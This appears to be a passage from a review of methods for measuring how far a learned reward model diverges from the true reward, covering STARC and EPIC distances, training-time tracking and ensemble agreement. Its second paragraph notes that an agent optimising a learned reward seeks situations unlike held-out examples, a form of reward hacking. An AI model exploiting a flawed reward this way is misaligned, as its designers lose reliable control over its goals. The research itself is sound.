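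Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) offer stronger guarantees in *STARC*. Their distances bound worst-case regret from below as well as above, so a large distance means that optimising the wrong reward can do harm. They show that EPIC provides neither bound under their definition of regret. But a STARC distance is defined for one environment with known rules of movement, so a small value on the training map guarantees nothing about a test map with different rules. Skalse and colleagues also explain that checking a learned reward on held-out examples isn't enough, because an agent that optimises the reward will seek out situations unlike those examples.

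Direct distances between learned and true rewards are useful for tracking a reward model while it trains. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that on a ten-by-ten grid, one such distance, EPIC, began to grow after 400,000 steps. Direct distances are less useful for predicting a single policy's score. In Baur and colleagues' trap grid, the reward closer to the true one produced the worse policy.

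When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and trusting the largest group that agree. This approach is poorly suited to forgotten terrain, because models that all lack the same information may agree, as Cao and Bansal's ensemble did in the slippery zone.
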